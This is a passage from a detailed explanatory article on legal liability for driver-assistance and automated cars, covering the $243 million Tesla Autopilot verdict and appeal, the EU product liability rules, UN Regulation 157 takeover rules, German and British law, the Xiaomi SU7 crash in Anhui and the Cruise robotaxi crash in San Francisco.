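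Tesla recorded all this and did little to restrict him. It has since introduced a one-week suspension. Moore thought such a rule would have kept Autopilot off that evening or taught McGee to pay attention. Tesla objected that suspensions would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that day. The judge found this argument persuasive but did not think it justified keeping Moore's opinion from the jury.

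Better monitoring might not have prevented the crash. McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so the sensor did not detect that he was distracted. A camera facing him could have detected that he was looking down, but Tesla said only four cars had one at the time. Without Autopilot, he might still have reached for the phone, but he would probably have had to look up sooner to keep the car in its lane.

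### What the driver believed

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking", and told police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. He later testified that he had known Autopilot would not stop for signs or red lights, and that driving safely was his responsibility. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash.

He also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. These statements are consistent, because a driver may know that the software ignores stop signs and still rely on it to avoid a solid object ahead.

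Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged that belief. In 2016 he said the radar would detect large, metallic or dense objects and make the car brake for them, even if the object were an alien spaceship. He added that this would probably work better with Autopilot on, because the computer would know the car's likely path. Tesla had also said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

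There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, though he thought he had watched videos about the car, possibly on Tesla's website. This makes it hard to prove that the marketing caused his mistake. The marketing matters more under one of the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design, which asks whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A company's public claims help form those expectations, including among people who cannot remember where they got them.

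Under that test, the Florida plaintiffs also did not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which plaintiffs in Texas generally must do. Tesla could still point to a Florida law that requires the jury to consider what was technically possible when the company made the car.

Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the driver in that case had been drinking. Benavides, by contrast, had no part in driving the Model S. If the jury had blamed McGee alone, her family could have collected only what he was able to pay.

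### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury valued the harm at $129 million before dividing it. Hanson Bridgett, an American law firm, puts the share for Benavides's parents at $59 million, and Tesla's motion gives Angulo's as $70 million. Tesla owes 33 per cent of each:

- 0.33 × $59 million = $19.5 million for the parents
- 0.33 × $70 million = $23.1 million for Angulo

Together these come to $42.6 million. McGee's 67 per cent would be $86.4 million, but he had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, so the jury's division did not determine what he paid. Tesla does not have to make up the difference, because in Florida each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault.

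The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages are meant to punish misconduct and deter others rather than compensate for a loss, and the jury did not reduce them for McGee's fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contrasts the size of this award with the jury's finding that the driver was primarily responsible. But a company's share of the cause does not show how badly it behaved. A manufacturer could be one-third responsible for a crash through an honest mistake, which would deserve no punishment, or by knowingly ignoring a danger.

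Tesla could have paid much less. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, and Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Alabama and Georgia.

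The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation. If that means the whole $129 million, the limit is $387 million, well above the award. Tesla argues that only its own $42.6 million share counts, which would lower the limit to $127.7 million, less than the award. It also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages further, to no more than the compensation it owes.

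| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The jury's award stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |

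Tesla's main argument for removing the punitive damages relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected such damages in another Autopilot case. The court emphasised that Tesla had followed industry practice and repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Federal judges who apply Florida law normally have to follow such a decision if the facts are close enough. Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases "materially identical", but the plaintiffs can point to differences, such as McGee's 23 strikeouts.

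The appeal could also lead to a new trial on all issues. The jury did not specify which of the alleged defects it accepted. Tesla argues that if the evidence for even one of them was too weak, the whole verdict must be thrown out, because the jury may have relied on that one. The AEB theory is probably the most vulnerable, since the plaintiffs found no car that would have passed.

On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. About three weeks earlier, a fundraising committee for Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to a firm that lobbies for Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The firm has many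 clients, and nobody has shown that the money was connected to the case.

Business groups made the argument about innovation at greater length in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), warning that manufacturers would abandon safety features if juries could punish them for not adding more. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

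Tesla's conduct partly supports the lawyers. It kept Autopilot when it introduced one-week suspensions, so a duty to deal with repeated misuse need not force driver assistance off the market. The business groups are more convincing about the size of the award. A company can plan for its share of the harm in a crash much more easily than for a penalty nearly five times as large.

The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September. In the latest step, on 9 November, Tesla again urged the court to overturn it, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

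### Settlements after the verdict

In September 2025, a month after the verdict, Tesla settled two lawsuits in California over fatal crashes in 2019. One crash killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado when a Tesla on Autopilot ran into the back of his father's vehicle. The terms of the settlements are confidential.

A settlement gives a family money without the years of appeals that the Benavides family has faced. But when a case settles, no jury decides whether the design was defective or how much the manufacturer was at fault. A settlement isn't an admission of fault either, since a company may pay just to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The Miami verdict doesn't bind later juries, but it gives lawyers on both sides a figure to use in negotiations.

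### Gardena: the driver in a criminal court

On 29 December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, another Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles. It ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, which allows a court to convict without an admission of guilt, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

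In both crashes, a Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction at high speed while its driver failed to stop it. But the criminal court could not find Riad 67 per cent guilty and assign the rest to Tesla. A flaw in the software might help a driver argue that his conduct was not grossly negligent, or persuade a judge to be lenient, but it would not make the manufacturer a defendant.

A prosecution on its own can therefore turn the driver into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, drawing attention away from the design of the system. McGee's admissions did not have that effect in the Miami trial, because the jury could accept everything he said about his own fault and still ask why Tesla had let him keep using Autopilot after 23 strikeouts.

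### The missing crash data

Much of the plaintiffs' case depended on the car's data, which took them more than a year to get. When a Tesla crashes, its Autopilot computer compiles a "snapshot" of what the sensors detected and what the software did, and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn the snapshot into a video that shows how the software interpreted the scene.

The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla already had the data when the plaintiffs first asked for it.

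The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it. They asked the judge to decide the case in their favour, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. In the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she did not find enough evidence of a deliberate cover-up. She noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they requested, with three months left before the trial, and ordered Tesla to pay the costs its failure had caused.

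In October 2025, Florida state judge Michael Robinson sanctioned Tesla in a different lawsuit for failing to hand over documents. Electrek later wrote that the judge in the Key Largo trial had imposed the sanctions, for "willful" violations, apparently confusing the two cases. Its earlier coverage had treated them separately.

The jury in Miami still heard a great deal about the missing data. Judge Bloom ruled that the missing data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla says this made the trial about a cover-up that the judge had not found. It quotes Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told a journalist she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the data. Cummings was not on the jury, so her opinion proves little about its reasons. But Tesla's objection is serious,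 because how a company handled data in 2023 is weak evidence of how safely it designed a car in 2019.

As the dispute also showed, the manufacturer often holds the best evidence of whether its software failed in a crash, and this problem will recur. In the Katy case, a Tesla executive published data favorable to the company within three days, but the plaintiffs in Miami had to recover potentially damaging data from the wreck.

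### The new European rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law, partly to address such problems. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law.

The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether a company sells it inside a car, as a download or as an online service. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software under its control, including updates. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

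An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. But once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, even without finding that the company acted in bad faith. In the Key Largo case, Judge Bloom refused to treat Autopilot as defective because the plaintiffs had not proved that Tesla withheld the data deliberately. Under the European rule, a company that claims to have lost its crash data would take a much greater risk, though it could still try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

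Courts must also presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that it is likely. This could help a family that cannot afford experts to reconstruct what a car's software did.

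None of these presumptions would settle a case like McGee's, because the plaintiffs eventually got the data and the car appears to have worked as Tesla designed it. A European court would still have to decide how much safety the public was entitled to expect from a car whose driver was not watching the road.

The greater difference would be in who pays. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to a victim is not reduced because a third party, such as a careless driver, helped cause the damage. The victim's own fault can reduce it, but Benavides and Angulo were only standing beside a parked car. If a European court found the Model S defective, it could hold Tesla liable for all of their compensation instead of 33 per cent, and Tesla would have to recover McGee's share from him. However, the directive provides no punitive damages and lets each country decide whether to compensate grief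 and suffering, which made up all of the compensatory damages in the Miami verdict.

A Model S sold in 2019 would stay under the old rules. But an update that substantially changes a car can count as putting a new product on the market, so a manufacturer that sends major new driving software to an older car may bring that car under the new rules.

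## Handing control back to the driver: rules in Germany and Britain, and a crash in China

In Tempe, Katy and Key Largo, the person behind the wheel had a duty to watch the road while software drove. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic, lifts that duty while it is active. The driver may watch a film but must take over when alerted. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, approved Drive Pilot in 2021 under UN Regulation No. 157.

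A driver who has been watching a film needs time to put things down, look at the road and work out what is happening. How much time they get depends on the technical rule, while traffic and liability law determine what they are responsible for if that time was too short.

### How a takeover request works

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h. The 2023 version, described below, allows up to 130 km/h.

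When a request is predictable, for example because the car is nearing its motorway exit, the car must issue it early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For system faults and surprises such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a takeover request. The car continuously checks that the driver is available by looking for signs such as blinking and head movements. If it cannot confirm at least two of these signs within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if nothing changes within another 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. The driver may therefore look away from the road but may not fall asleep.

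If a car is travelling at 95 km/h and the driver does not respond to a request, the sequence is as follows:

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and turns off films on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more urgent and adds vibration or a similar physical signal | 106 m |
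| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and begins to stop | 264 m |
| About 16.6 s | Comes to a halt, if it slows at 4 m/s² | 351 m |

The software keeps driving throughout the first ten seconds. After that, it normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It stops the car in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself. Otherwise, the car stops in its own lane. After a severe fault, the software may begin to stop the car immediately.

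Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so the rule requires any system that works above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. There may still be no free hard shoulder or gap in the traffic.

### When ten seconds are not available

The ten-second minimum only helps if the car detects a problem well in advance. At 95 km/h, the rule requires the sensors to detect obstacles at least 83 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.1 seconds. If the car first detected a stationary vehicle at that range, it could not give the driver ten seconds' warning.

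The software therefore has to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane by itself, at any speed it operates at. If avoiding a collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, using its full braking power if necessary or steering around the obstacle where appropriate. At 95 km/h, a car reaches that point about 70 metres from a stationary obstacle. This also applies during a takeover request, so the software is not allowed to issue a warning and leave the last two seconds to the driver.

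A driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel after the car requests it is enough only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road. A sensor that only detects hands on the wheel, like the one in McGee's Tesla, would not be enough.

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed provisions allow exceptions. The software may reduce or ignore steering or pedal input that would create an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching the system off until the danger has passed. These exceptions protect against a driver who wakes suddenly and wrenches the wheel, but they also mean that a driver who has correctly spotted a software error may have to wait for control.

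Once the driver has taken over, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to a Level 2 system that continues to steer or control speed. It can reduce its steering support gradually, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) stays on, but the driver does everything else. This avoids having both the driver and the car appear to be driving while neither is monitoring the road.

### Who is liable under German law

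A victim in Germany can claim compensation without first finding out who was driving. The car's keeper, usually the person who runs it and pays for it, is liable for injuries and damage from its operation even without being at fault. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a software fault does not normally count. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, the law doubles the usual limit on this liability, to €10 million for personal injury.

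The driver is also liable, unless they can show that they took proper care. This applies to someone using Drive Pilot, because under the Road Traffic Act a person who switches on an automated system and uses it to drive remains the driver even when not steering (*§§ 1*, in the edition by the German legal publisher Haufe).

That person may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over "without delay" when the system requests it. They must also take over if they notice, or if obvious circumstances should make them notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer apply. The driver's probable position at each stage is:

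| Stage | Driver's duty | Driver's position after a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is driving normally | Remain able to respond | Probably not at fault |
| Something is obviously wrong, but there is no request | Take over without delay | At fault if they should have noticed |
| The car requests a takeover | Take over without delay | At fault if they hesitated unreasonably |
| The car stops itself after no response | The same duty | Probably at fault, unless suddenly taken ill |
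| The software brakes for a sudden hazard | No new duty if there was no warning | Probably not at fault |
| The driver has taken over | Drive as usual | Same as in any other car |

The keeper is liable to the victim at every stage, and the manufacturer may also be liable if a defect contributed to the crash. For example, if the request to take over came too late, the manufacturer may be liable for the design even though the driver was trying to steer.

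German law generally understands "without delay" as without culpable hesitation, so a driver does not have to react instantly. A driver who takes four seconds to put down a book and check the mirrors has a good case, unlike one who ignores the warning until the end of a film scene. But the statute sets no time limit in seconds, and the ten seconds in the technical rule do not automatically excuse a driver who uses all of them.

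The duty to notice obvious circumstances is harder to reconcile with permission to look away. A driver should notice a burst tyre or smoke in the cabin even while reading, but might easily miss a temporary road sign. According to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, objected that the 2017 bill introducing these rules largely shifted the remaining risks to the driver. A further amendment, the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which the Bundesrat approved in May, replaces the term "highly or fully automated" driving with "automated" driving.

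### Recorded data and Mercedes's promise

To help settle disputes, German law requires the car to record its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover or a technical fault occurs. *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*, a position paper from the motoring club ADAC, argues that people should answer only for their own culpable mistakes. It also points out that the law did not specify how people entitled to the data would get it.

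The UN regulation adds events to the record, including emergency manoeuvres and any suppression of the driver's inputs. The times need to be accurate only to within one second, which is enough to show whether a driver took three seconds or nine to respond but could leave doubt in a crash where everything happened within two seconds. The regulation does not require a record of where the driver was looking.

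After paying a victim, the keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This is difficult because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data, so the keeper's insurance may end up paying for a mistake that neither the keeper nor the driver made. The new European product liability rules let courts order the disclosure of evidence, which could make such claims easier.

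Motoring journalists widely reported in 2022 that Mercedes would accept legal responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was in control. In Germany, even a binding promise of that kind would mainly affect who bears the cost in the end, because the victim can claim from the keeper's insurer anyway. The driver would still have a duty to respond to a takeover request, and a company cannot take on a driver's criminal conviction.

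### Why Mercedes and BMW dropped Level 3

Mercedes no longer offers Drive Pilot in the new S-Class, presented in January 2026. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) calls the decision a pause. Drive Pilot was the only system for private cars in the United States that let drivers take their eyes off the road, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW is removing its Level 3 system from the 7 Series, and Stellantis, which owns Fiat and Peugeot, shelved its programme in 2025.

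Drive Pilot cost around €6,000 extra. Even after the KBA raised its speed limit in 2025, it worked at up to 95 km/h only in the right-hand lane of a motorway and behind another vehicle. BMW's system stopped at 60 km/h, so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. S&P Global (2026) says the regular deactivations also disappointed customers. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

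The companies attributed their decisions to cost and demand, not liability. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages mention the cost of the extra sensors and computing power, but consider the lack of common international rules the main obstacle to selling Levels 3 and 4 more widely. Liability may still have influenced the companies, because a manufacturer that tells drivers they may look away gives up one of its best defences after a crash.

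In the S-Class, Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot with what it calls "Level 2++", a more capable assistance system that also works in cities. It does more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, on more kinds of road, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Customers may well prefer it because they can use it on most journeys. It also brings back the risk of automation complacency, which the NTSB identified in Tempe.

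Mercedes is still working on Level 3 and, WardsAuto reports, is developing a version for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the maximum under the UN regulation. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, so its sensors would have to cope with many more hazards that the driver has no time to handle.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, in eastern China, and caught fire. The three university students in the car, who were on their way to a civil service examination, all died. It was the first reported fatal crash involving a car from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that had started selling cars a year earlier.

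The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 system that controls speed, changes lanes and follows motorway junctions. Roadworks had closed part of the motorway and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway, with barriers along the route. The car was the basic version of the SU7, which relied on cameras and had no lidar, according to Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025).

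Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data within days:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22:27:17 | Driver activates NOA at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Car issues a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | Car warns the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Car detects an obstacle, issues a warning and starts to slow down |
| Within a second | Driver takes over, brakes and steers |
| About three seconds later | Car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

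CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) reports the two earlier warnings, and KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports the final interval. Because the log uses whole seconds, a three-second interval could have lasted anywhere between two and four seconds.

That uncertainty affects whether the driver could have stopped in time. If the driver took over one second after the warning and hit the barrier three seconds later, the car was about 121 metres away when it issued the warning. Braking fully at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have stopped it about 8 metres short. If the car hit the barrier only two seconds after the driver took over, the distance was about 91 metres, and with the same response the car would have hit the barrier at 67 km/h.

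The car braked gently, slowing from 116 to 97 km/h in three seconds, which requires less than 2 m/s², and it kept about 70 per cent of its kinetic energy. However, the driver was also steering and may not have realised at first how completely the barrier blocked the way.

At that point, the software could have done better than any driver. Full braking from 116 km/h takes 65 metres, so on either estimate the car could have stopped in time by braking hard when it detected the obstacle. A Level 3 system approved for that speed under the UN regulation would have to detect obstacles at least 122 metres ahead and be able to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help. The Xiaomi detected the barrier at perhaps the same distance, but its software only slowed the car and left the rest to the driver.

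As with the house in Katy, ordinary AEB might not have responded to the barrier. Xiaomi has also faced questions about whether the occupants could get out, and told Chinese journalists that all four doors have mechanical emergency releases that work without the battery. The releases are in the storage compartments of the door panels, where a passenger in a burning car could have trouble finding them.

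Authorities in the city of Tongling set up a special investigation team, according to Shen, a reporter for Jiemian News. Xiaomi handed over the car's data and promised to cooperate. The published account of the final seconds therefore comes from a company with an interest in the result, and such a timeline cannot establish whether the driver, Xiaomi or whoever laid out the roadworks was legally at fault.

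The OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the deaths directly to the system's malfunction or failure to operate safely. The log is not enough to establish that. A Level 2 system that warns of an obstacle and slows down may be working as designed, and the better question is whether its makers should have designed it to rely on a driver with so little time left.

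### China's response

In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do and to test software thoroughly before sending updates to customers' cars. In September it published a draft compulsory national standard for Level 2 systems, including requirements to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The ministry planned to apply it from 2027.

Better monitoring addresses one part of the problem. The Xiaomi had already warned its driver twice, but the second warning came nearly eight minutes before the crash, or about 15 kilometres at 116 km/h. A camera that kept checking the driver's gaze might have helped them notice the roadworks signs, but it would not have given them more time after the obstacle warning.

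China also continued to approve more automation. In December 2025 the ministry granted its first permits for Level 3 cars, allowing one model each from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand to operate on designated roads at limited speeds. In February 2026 it issued a standard that requires mechanical door releases on new models from 2027, after several electric car fires in which people could not open the doors.

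### Britain's "user-in-charge"

Britain chose to change the driver's legal role before allowing self-driving cars onto the market. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 and requires the government to authorise a vehicle before its software may legally take over. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it.

Every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. This company must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the standard, and regulators can penalise it if the vehicle does not. For journeys with nobody ready to take over, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle.

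If the car may need a person to take over, whoever sits in the driving position becomes the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is active, that person commits no offence by the way the car drives. If the software speeds or runs a red light, the authorities investigate the company instead. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

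The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must give the person enough time to prepare and take control, and it must drive safely in the meantime and cope if they fail to respond. The immunity lasts until this period ends, when the person becomes responsible even if they have done nothing. If they take control earlier, they become the driver from that moment.

The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under a separate British law from 2018, the insurer first pays anyone injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The outcome for victims is similar in Germany, where the car's keeper is liable.

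None of this protects any driver yet, and anyone using driver assistance in Britain today is still the driver. As of June 2026, the government had listed no vehicles as automated under the 2018 law (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). It expects to complete the regulations for the new Act by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

### The "careful and competent" driver

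The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which the government must consider when it authorises a vehicle. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date.

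*Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation document, sets the minimum standard for self-driving cars at the level of a careful and competent driver. Such a driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported this standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for machines that never get tired, while others doubted that self-driving cars could reach it.

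The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that the new UN rules on automated driving use the same benchmark. A stricter British standard could delay cars that would already make the roads safer. This is a reasonable argument for a minimum standard, but it depends on someone being able to say what a careful and competent driver would have done. The Dutch vehicle authority has proposed defining the benchmark for automated lane keeping more concretely, as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

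The British draft lists behaviours to assess, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law, but sets no target for crashes. A car's crash rate is unknown before it reaches the road, and early fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics. A car can behave correctly in tests and still fail in a rare situation, so the Act also requires the government to monitor the fleet and report every year.

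The statement does not cover handing control back to the user-in-charge, which the department says other parts of the regulations will deal with. The department has not yet settled how long a transition demand must last, so it is not known how much time a British user-in-charge will get.

### Fairness between groups of road users

Making the roads safer on average could still leave some people worse off. Suppose self-driving cars reduced serious injuries among people in cars from 1,000 to 600 a year but increased them among cyclists from 100 to 110. The total would fall by more than a third, but cyclists would be worse off.

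Two of the ten draft principles address this. Under the sixth, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", and its explanation adds that they should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh requires them to interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and mentions children, older people and disabled people.

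The sixth principle is ambiguous about the additional cyclist injuries. Improving safety for all would rule them out, but a ban on disproportionate increases in risk might allow them. The draft sets no threshold for "disproportionate" and does not specify whether to compare cyclists' risk with their own previous risk or with the benefit to everyone else.

The principle would also be hard to enforce with the available data. An annual total of around 100 injuries will often vary by ten or more through chance alone. The department considers the first deployments too small to test even an overall numerical standard, and a test for each group would need far more data. It could still help before authorisation if the government asked companies for separate results on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

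### Responsibility and the time to act

Of these arrangements, the British Act best matches a person's criminal responsibility to the time they have to act. The user-in-charge cannot be guilty of a driving offence for what the software does before they have had a proper chance to take over. This judgement assumes the regulations give people enough time, and no court or crash has tested the system.

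Germany offers a clearer minimum in practice, because the UN regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop, except after a severe fault. The regulation also requires the software to handle emergencies itself. But German traffic law does not adopt this ten-second period. It presumes that the driver was at fault and expects them to notice obvious problems without being asked, so a driver who relied on the ten seconds could still have to explain why they did not act sooner.

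The Xiaomi's driver had the worst match between responsibility and time to act. As the supervisor of a Level 2 system, they were responsible for all 17 minutes of automated driving, but they had only about four seconds to respond after the obstacle warning. The usual justification is that they should have been watching and could have seen the roadworks earlier. This is fair for a driver who ignored clear signs, but 17 minutes of uneventful supervision does not prepare a driver for an emergency.

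The British approach also has a drawback. If the software misses a hazard and never issues a transition demand, a user-in-charge who sees the hazard has no duty under driving law to intervene, whereas a German driver must act if the problem is obvious. Taking over would also make the British user responsible for what happens next. Most people would brake anyway to save themselves, but they may have less reason to when the danger is to someone else, such as a motorcyclist in the next lane.

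## Robotaxis without a driver: the Cruise and Waymo collisions with pedestrians

A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to warn or hand control back to. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a woman and then dragged her along the road. In Santa Monica, near Los Angeles, in January 2026, a car run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old girl near a school. Both cars were empty. Software controlled the braking under rules engineers had set in advance, and the companies' remote staff became involved only after the impact.

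### The San Francisco crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

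Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieces the timing together from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent:

| Time from impact | Cruise car | Pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.9 s before | 5.5 mph (9 km/h), accelerating | Enters the crosswalk |
| 5.3 s before | 13.5 mph (22 km/h), accelerating | Leaves the Cruise car's lane |
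| 4.7 s before | Accelerating | Stops in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 s before | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| 0.78 s before | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) | Lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| 0.25 s before | 19.1 mph (31 km/h); software commands braking and steering | In the lane |
| 0 | Hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | |
| 0.23 s after | Front wheel runs over her | |
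| 1.78 s after | Stops | Under the car |
| 1.83 s after | Starts to pull over | The car drags her about 20 feet (6 metres) |
| 8.8 s after | Stops for good | Still under the car |

Exponent found that the car would have missed her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. A rough calculation supports this. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 18.4 mph stops in 4.2 metres, which left the software about 0.28 seconds to respond. It took 0.53 seconds, and a human driver would have taken longer.

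But a human driver might have started braking earlier. The Cruise car travelled about 23 metres between the moment the Nissan hit the woman and the moment it hit her itself. A driver who saw the first collision, took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked fully would have stopped about 7 metres short. Some drivers would have been looking elsewhere, though Exponent accepted that at least some would have braked or swerved. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, Cruise's software had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but nothing in the software checked whether two other road users might hit each other.

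Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while she was still crossing its lane. Its speed more than doubled in those 2.6 seconds because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. He thinks this may have broken a California rule. Drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down or take any other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so a breach is arguable but not certain. The acceleration left the car less time to respond when she came back.

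### Why the car moved again

Like other driverless systems, Cruise's software was designed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" after a problem, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. After a collision, the car would either stay where it was or pull out of traffic, depending on how the software classified the collision.

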